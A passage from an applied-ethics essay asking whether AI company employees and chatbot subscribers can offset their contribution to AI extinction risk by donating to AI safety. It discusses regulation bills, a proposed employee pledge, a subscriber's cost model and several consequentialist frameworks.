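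Even a real vote in the United States would leave out about 96 percent of humanity. Majorities are also limited in what they may decide. A town may vote to raise a speed limit over some residents' objections, but the patients on a hospital ward may not vote to test a dangerous drug on the one who refuses. The difference seems to be partly that the town needs some speed limit, while the ward doesn't need the experiment. AI is more like the speed limit in that everyone has to live with the same decision about whether to build superintelligence. But a 10 percent chance of death is far more than any town could reasonably impose on people who voted against it.

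Laws could set terms on which people may endanger each other with AI, as licences, insurance and speed limits do for driving. Members of the US Congress have proposed bills that would let the government block dangerous models, but none is law. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Another proposal, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable when their models harm other people in unintended ways and would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

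Advance approval by officials comes closest to consent, because those officials answer, at least indirectly, to some of the people at risk. Limits on capability growth would apply most directly to the engineer's work. Liability would help the victims of a cyberattack, but after human extinction there would be no courts to enforce it.

If Congress passed such a law and a regulator approved her company's next model, the engineer would have a partial answer to Americans who objected to the risk she helps impose. People in other countries could still say that nobody who represents them had agreed to it. She now has no such answer for anyone, and donating more wouldn't give her one, because the people she endangers have no say over her donations or her work.

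## AI employees who would donate to offset their work

By August 2026, people who worry about AI risk were debating a pledge online. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, had proposed it for safety staff at AI companies. Those who signed would promise not to work on capabilities, to take on any project, including one the company called safety work, only if they expected it to do more good than harm, and to keep in touch with people outside the companies who could criticise their plans. Gao had followed roughly these rules for five years at OpenAI.

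One reader proposed a more lenient pledge that would let employees keep accelerating capabilities if they donated to AI safety to offset some or all of the effect. The engineer already does this, so the argument that followed was largely about people like her.

The proposer wanted to know what share of their salary an employee would have to donate to offset the harm of their work. Another participant guessed about 100 percent on average, with wide variation. They reasoned that a unit of safety does about 20 times as much good as a unit of capabilities does harm, but safety is hard to buy with money. If a donated dollar bought as much safety as a dollar of salary buys capabilities, donating 5 percent of the salary would be enough. The guess of 100 percent therefore implies that a donated dollar buys only about a twentieth as much.

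The proposer was more interested in having every employee give 10 percent. The proposer estimated that the world spends about 1,000 times as much on capabilities as on safety, and that a universal pledge might bring the ratio down to 10 to 1. The 10 to 1 ratio is right only if AI companies spend nearly all their money on salaries. If salaries were a fifth of their spending, the ratio would be about 50 to 1. The people who offered these numbers acknowledged that all of them were guesses.

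Donations of this kind may soon be large. According to The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026), many of Anthropic's founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that favours causes such as AI safety and global health. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the seven cofounders hold about $99 billion in stock at the latest private price. The founders may not intend their pledge as an offset, and a filing describes it as voluntary and revocable.

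A gift that the donor can still cancel is a weaker offset than one already made. Suppose the engineer does her work now and promises to donate later. If there is a two-in-three chance that she keeps the promise, her donations avert 80 deaths in expectation, as many as her work adds. If the chance is any lower, she increases expected deaths overall.

Each dollar may also buy less safety as donations grow. *Regranting in 2026*, which announces a programme that lets individuals choose projects to fund, describes a lack of good opportunities for the money that people expect from Anthropic and OpenAI. It asks AI company employees to pay for some of the grants they select, as the organisation Manifund first tried with Gao. If good projects stay scarce, employees will need to give a larger share of their salary to offset their work.

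### What a chatbot subscriber would owe

Someone who merely pays for a chatbot contributes far less than an engineer. One Claude subscriber built a simple model of how much such a customer would have to give to AI safety charities in 2026. It follows a dollar of subscription money through four steps:

- The dollar raises the company's valuation. A typical startup in 2025 was worth 7 times its revenue, though Anthropic raised money at 36 times.
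- The company raises and spends between 5 and 20 percent of the added value.
- This extra spending is a tiny share of what all the leading AI companies spend in a year, which the model puts at $66 billion. (The fundraising figures behind that number actually seem to give $84 billion, which would lower the result by about a fifth.)
- The customer owes the same share of what it would cost to offset the harm from all that spending. The model assumes this would take 10 to 100 times the $30 million to $100 million a year that the subscriber thinks the AI safety community now spends.

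For example, a customer's dollar might add $7 to the company's valuation and lead to 70 cents of extra spending. If offsetting the whole industry cost $5 billion, the customer would owe about 5 cents. With Anthropic's multiple of 36 and the highest value in each range, the customer would owe $1.09. The model's median is 6 cents, but a small chance of a much larger figure raises the mean to 87 cents. At the mean, a $20 monthly subscription would call for a donation of about $17 a month. The subscriber decided to round up to $240 a year.

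That mean may be more than a donor needs to give to break even in expectation. Suppose a subscription does 1 unit of harm, and a donated dollar is equally likely to prevent 10 units or half a unit. The required donation is either 10 cents or $2, for a mean of $1.05. But a dollar prevents 5.25 units on average, so about 19 cents would satisfy premise N1.

The subscriber had larger doubts. Nobody knows what it would cost to offset the harm the AI companies cause, and the model assumes that enough money would make AI safe, an assumption the subscriber called clearly false. The subscriber also wasn't sure that offsetting makes sense, or that giving money to Anthropic is harmful if it is the least dangerous company.

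Even a small contribution could matter. Suppose a year's spending by the industry adds 1 percentage point to the chance that everyone dies, and each dollar adds an equal share. A $240 subscription that leads to $168 of extra spending then adds about 0.2 expected deaths. That is 1/400 of what the engineer adds, but more than 200 times what Nikita's flight adds.

The subscriber still has a better case than the engineer, because the subscriber only helps pay for what the company decides to build. But that is a reason to think the subscription might be permissible without any donation. If it isn't permissible without one, a donation to general research leaves the added danger in place, just as the engineer's does.

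### Murder, pollution permits and the end of the world

Several participants in the discussion of Gao's pledge disliked the offsetting proposal. One thought that such economic reasoning helps people escape their obligations, and asked what would happen if the law let people offset murder. The proposer replied that offsetting murder does seem strange, but that hardly anyone thinks working on capabilities is as bad. Carbon offsets seem fine, and governments already charge companies for permission to make noise or pollute.

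The proposer is right that the engineer is not a murderer. But the proposed pledge differs from the permits it is compared to, because employees would set their own price and issue their own permits, with no official who could refuse them.

Another participant said that nothing offsets building something that ends the world, and added that offsetting often costs far more than the people who do it would pay. The second objection is about cost, which a rich enough employee could cover. If averting an expected death cost $50,000, offsetting the engineer's 80 expected deaths would cost $4 million. The first objection would hold at any price, but it fits someone who knowingly releases a lethal system better than one employee who adds 1 in 100 million to the risk.

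A third critic worried that an employee who works on safety at an AI company and then donates to AI safety offsets nothing if that strategy is mistaken, because the donation supports the same mistake. Participants had already argued about reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. Its developers presented it at least partly as safety work, but one participant argued that it greatly sped up the AI race. Another replied that alignment techniques generally improve capabilities too, so anyone who refuses to advance capabilities will contribute nothing to alignment.

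If both are right, a donor can't assume that safety research makes AI safer on balance. Suppose an employee adds as much risk as the engineer and donates to research that will lower the risk by 1.5 in 100 million if it works as intended, but raise it by 0.5 in 100 million if it mainly makes AI more useful. The donation offsets the work in expectation only if the research has at least a 75 percent chance of working as intended.

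The third critic advised supporting something that hedges against one's own harm. For someone who speeds up AI, the obvious choice is an effort to slow it down. But that is forestalling, which Barry and Cullity think generally doesn't count. The proposer agreed that donors need help to get what they are trying to buy, but didn't say how an employee should choose between these kinds of donation.

### The incentive to keep earning

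Gao's pledge would give an employee a reason to refuse a harmful assignment. One participant pointed out that a pledge to donate does the opposite, because people who give to causes they admire have an extra motive to keep earning and to do whatever the company asks. This participant thought the only financial pledge that would help employees resist such pressure is one to give nearly everything they earn above about $100,000 to a random, ineffective charity.

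That would be a terrible waste of money, but the worry behind it is reasonable, and even more serious for people who own stock. When a founder has promised 80 percent of their shares, every dollar those shares gain means 80 cents more for charity, even if the gain comes from releasing a model too soon.

The pledge also invites wishful thinking. There is little evidence for either the 10 percent or the 100 percent figure, and an employee on $500,000 who accepts the lower one keeps $450,000 more. In *What just happened?*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo criticises a related habit he calls "jumping down the slippery slope", in which people decide that an outcome is so inevitable that their own contribution hardly matters, and end up doing a lot to bring it about.

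Readers of Ngo's essay disagreed about whether firm moral rules prevent this. One argued that someone who judges acts by their consequences can always find new evidence for joining an AI company, while a community's established rules are harder to bend. Another replied that people can also choose convenient rules, and disagree about whether any rule forbids advancing capabilities. Gao's pledge has this weakness too, because employees would judge for themselves whether a project does more good than harm. But employees who work on capabilities can't easily convince themselves that they don't.

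### When the work pays for the donation

The engineer could make the same donations from savings or from a job elsewhere, so the necessity exception doesn't apply to her. Some employees couldn't give nearly as much without the dangerous job. Suppose a colleague's work also adds 80 expected deaths. He earns $600,000 after tax, lives on $100,000 and donates the other $500,000. Elsewhere he would earn $150,000 and donate $50,000, so $450,000 of his giving depends on the job.

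If averting one expected death costs $1,000, the extra money averts 450 expected deaths, or about 5.6 for each one he adds. If it costs $5,000, as Berkey's cost rule might require him to assume, the extra money averts only 90, or about 1.1 for each one he adds.

On Foerster's definition, this extra money isn't an offset, because the colleague couldn't give it without doing the work. It is more like the rescue that requires stepping on a man's foot, except that stepping on the foot clears the path to the five people, while the colleague's work doesn't protect anyone. The work only produces a salary, as adding poison to the well produced the money for the enzyme. An assassin who gives each fee to a malaria charity may also save more people than he kills, but very few of us would accept that as a defence.

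The colleague's case is much better than the assassin's, because he adds a tiny risk for everyone, doesn't want anybody to die, and protects the same people he endangers. He has a serious argument at 5.6 to 1 but almost none at 1.1 to 1. He also has a strong financial interest in believing that the lower price is correct.

### Could she donate without doing the work?

Critics of the engineer often raise the option of donating without doing the work. Askell calls this kind of option BEST, and considers the argument that offsetting is never permissible because BEST is always better. That argument would also count against premise N2, that it is permissible to do neither act. Askell also replies that an offset is by definition something the person wouldn't otherwise have done, so it seems irrelevant that they could have done it anyway.

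This reply takes a side in a dispute between actualists and possibilists. In Askell's example, you have papers to grade tonight, and your friends will be mildly disappointed if you don't come to the cinema. You could go and then grade the papers, but you know you would fall asleep instead. Possibilists think you should go, because the best thing you could do is go and then grade the papers. Actualists think you should stay at home, because what you should do now depends on what you would actually do later. Askell finds the possibilist's answer implausible.

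Now suppose the engineer would donate nothing if she left her job. Staying would then lead to 40 fewer expected deaths than leaving. As Foerster explains, maximising consequentialists, who require the best results, disagree about such a case. The possibilists among them forbid the work, because she could donate without it and avert 120 expected deaths. The actualists permit it. They must also forbid her to leave, since leaving would have worse results, so her unwillingness to donate if she left would give her a duty to keep a dangerous job.

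That is hard to accept. By the same reasoning, a man who would beat up two strangers if he didn't beat up one would have a duty to beat up one, even though only his temper keeps him from leaving everyone alone. The cinema example is more persuasive because people have limited control over whether they fall asleep. The engineer would consciously decide each month to keep her money, and she could even set up a standing order from her savings before she resigned.

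Other people can take her unwillingness as given. A friend who knows that she would stop donating if she resigned might reasonably hesitate to talk her into resigning. The friend can still think her work is wrong, because the friend is trying to get the best results from someone who won't do everything she should.

### Doing enough good

Satisficing consequentialists require people to do enough good, which may be less than the most they could do. Foerster points out that their verdict on offsetting depends on whether the requirement covers each act or a person's whole life. Suppose "enough" means averting 30 expected deaths, and the engineer does nothing else that matters. If the requirement covers her life, she passes, because her work and donations together avert a net 40. If it covers each act, her work fails, because it adds 80 expected deaths and her donations are separate acts.

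The whole-life version would allow the engineer to offset her work with donations, but it would also permit far too much else. A surgeon who has saved hundreds of patients could murder one, since he would still have done enough good, and Marvin could burn down the house if he had given enough to fire safety.

A rule consequentialist asks instead which rules would have the best results. If everyone obeyed the rules, the best one would presumably require AI employees to donate and find other work. Foerster notes that the answer may change if people accept the rules but often break them, because more people may follow an easier rule.

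A colleague who does the same work as the engineer but gives nothing adds 80 expected deaths. If he gave as much as she does, there would be 120 fewer expected deaths. If he also resigned, there would be 200 fewer. So a pledge to stay and give would do more good than a pledge to resign and give only if more than five-thirds as many people kept it. For example, if 6 percent of employees would resign and give, more than 10 percent would have to stay and give.

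This is probably the best argument for the lenient pledge, and it could well be right about the numbers. But a pledge that makes the work look respectable might attract people who would otherwise stay out of the industry. And because the argument is about which rule to promote, someone who is able and willing to keep the stricter rule can't excuse herself by pointing out that most of her colleagues wouldn't.

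### What a donation can still achieve

Even if a donation doesn't make the engineer's work permissible, it may make the work less wrong, which Foerster calls partial offsetting, or make her less blameworthy. Foerster's argument about blame uses the philosopher Julia Markovits's theory that people deserve praise for an act to the extent that they do it for the reasons that justify it. A safety donation is justified because it protects people. If the engineer gives only to avoid becoming a worse person, her motive has little to do with protecting people, and she earns no praise to offset the blame.

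She might instead give because she doesn't want to leave the world more dangerous. That motive is at least partly about other people, so she deserves some praise. Most donors probably have both motives. Someone with mixed motives can still deserve a lot of praise for an act as impressive as Foerster's kidney donation, even if they deserve only 5 percent of the praise it could earn.

She could test which motive is stronger by imagining learning that another funder would have paid for her project anyway. If she mainly wanted a clear conscience, she might be content to have given the money, but if she wanted people to be safer, she would look for a project that still needed it.

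Foerster also describes a more modest alternative to offsetting, called moral triaging. Most people will do only so much for moral reasons before they give up, so Foerster recommends that they rank their duties by how much each achieves for the effort it takes, rather than by importance. Someone who finds it very hard to stop eating meat and easy to give $200 to an animal charity should give the $200 first.

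Suppose each expected death the engineer causes counts for twice as much as one she averts. Changing jobs would then be worth 160 points and donating 120. Suppose also that changing jobs would take 10 units of effort and donating 4. If she is willing to make only 8 units of effort, she won't change jobs, and a ranking that puts changing jobs first may lead her to do nothing. Foerster's ranking puts donating first, so she donates.

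The ranking can also go wrong. If she is willing to put in 10 units of effort, she could change jobs, but donating first leaves her only 6, which isn't enough. She then achieves 120 points instead of 160, unless she can use the remaining effort for something worth more than 40. Foerster's method works best for people with many small duties to choose from, and less well for someone whose most important duty is a single large one.

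Triaging doesn't make anything permissible, so an engineer who donates first still has a duty to find other work. She would not have that duty if her donations had really offset her work.
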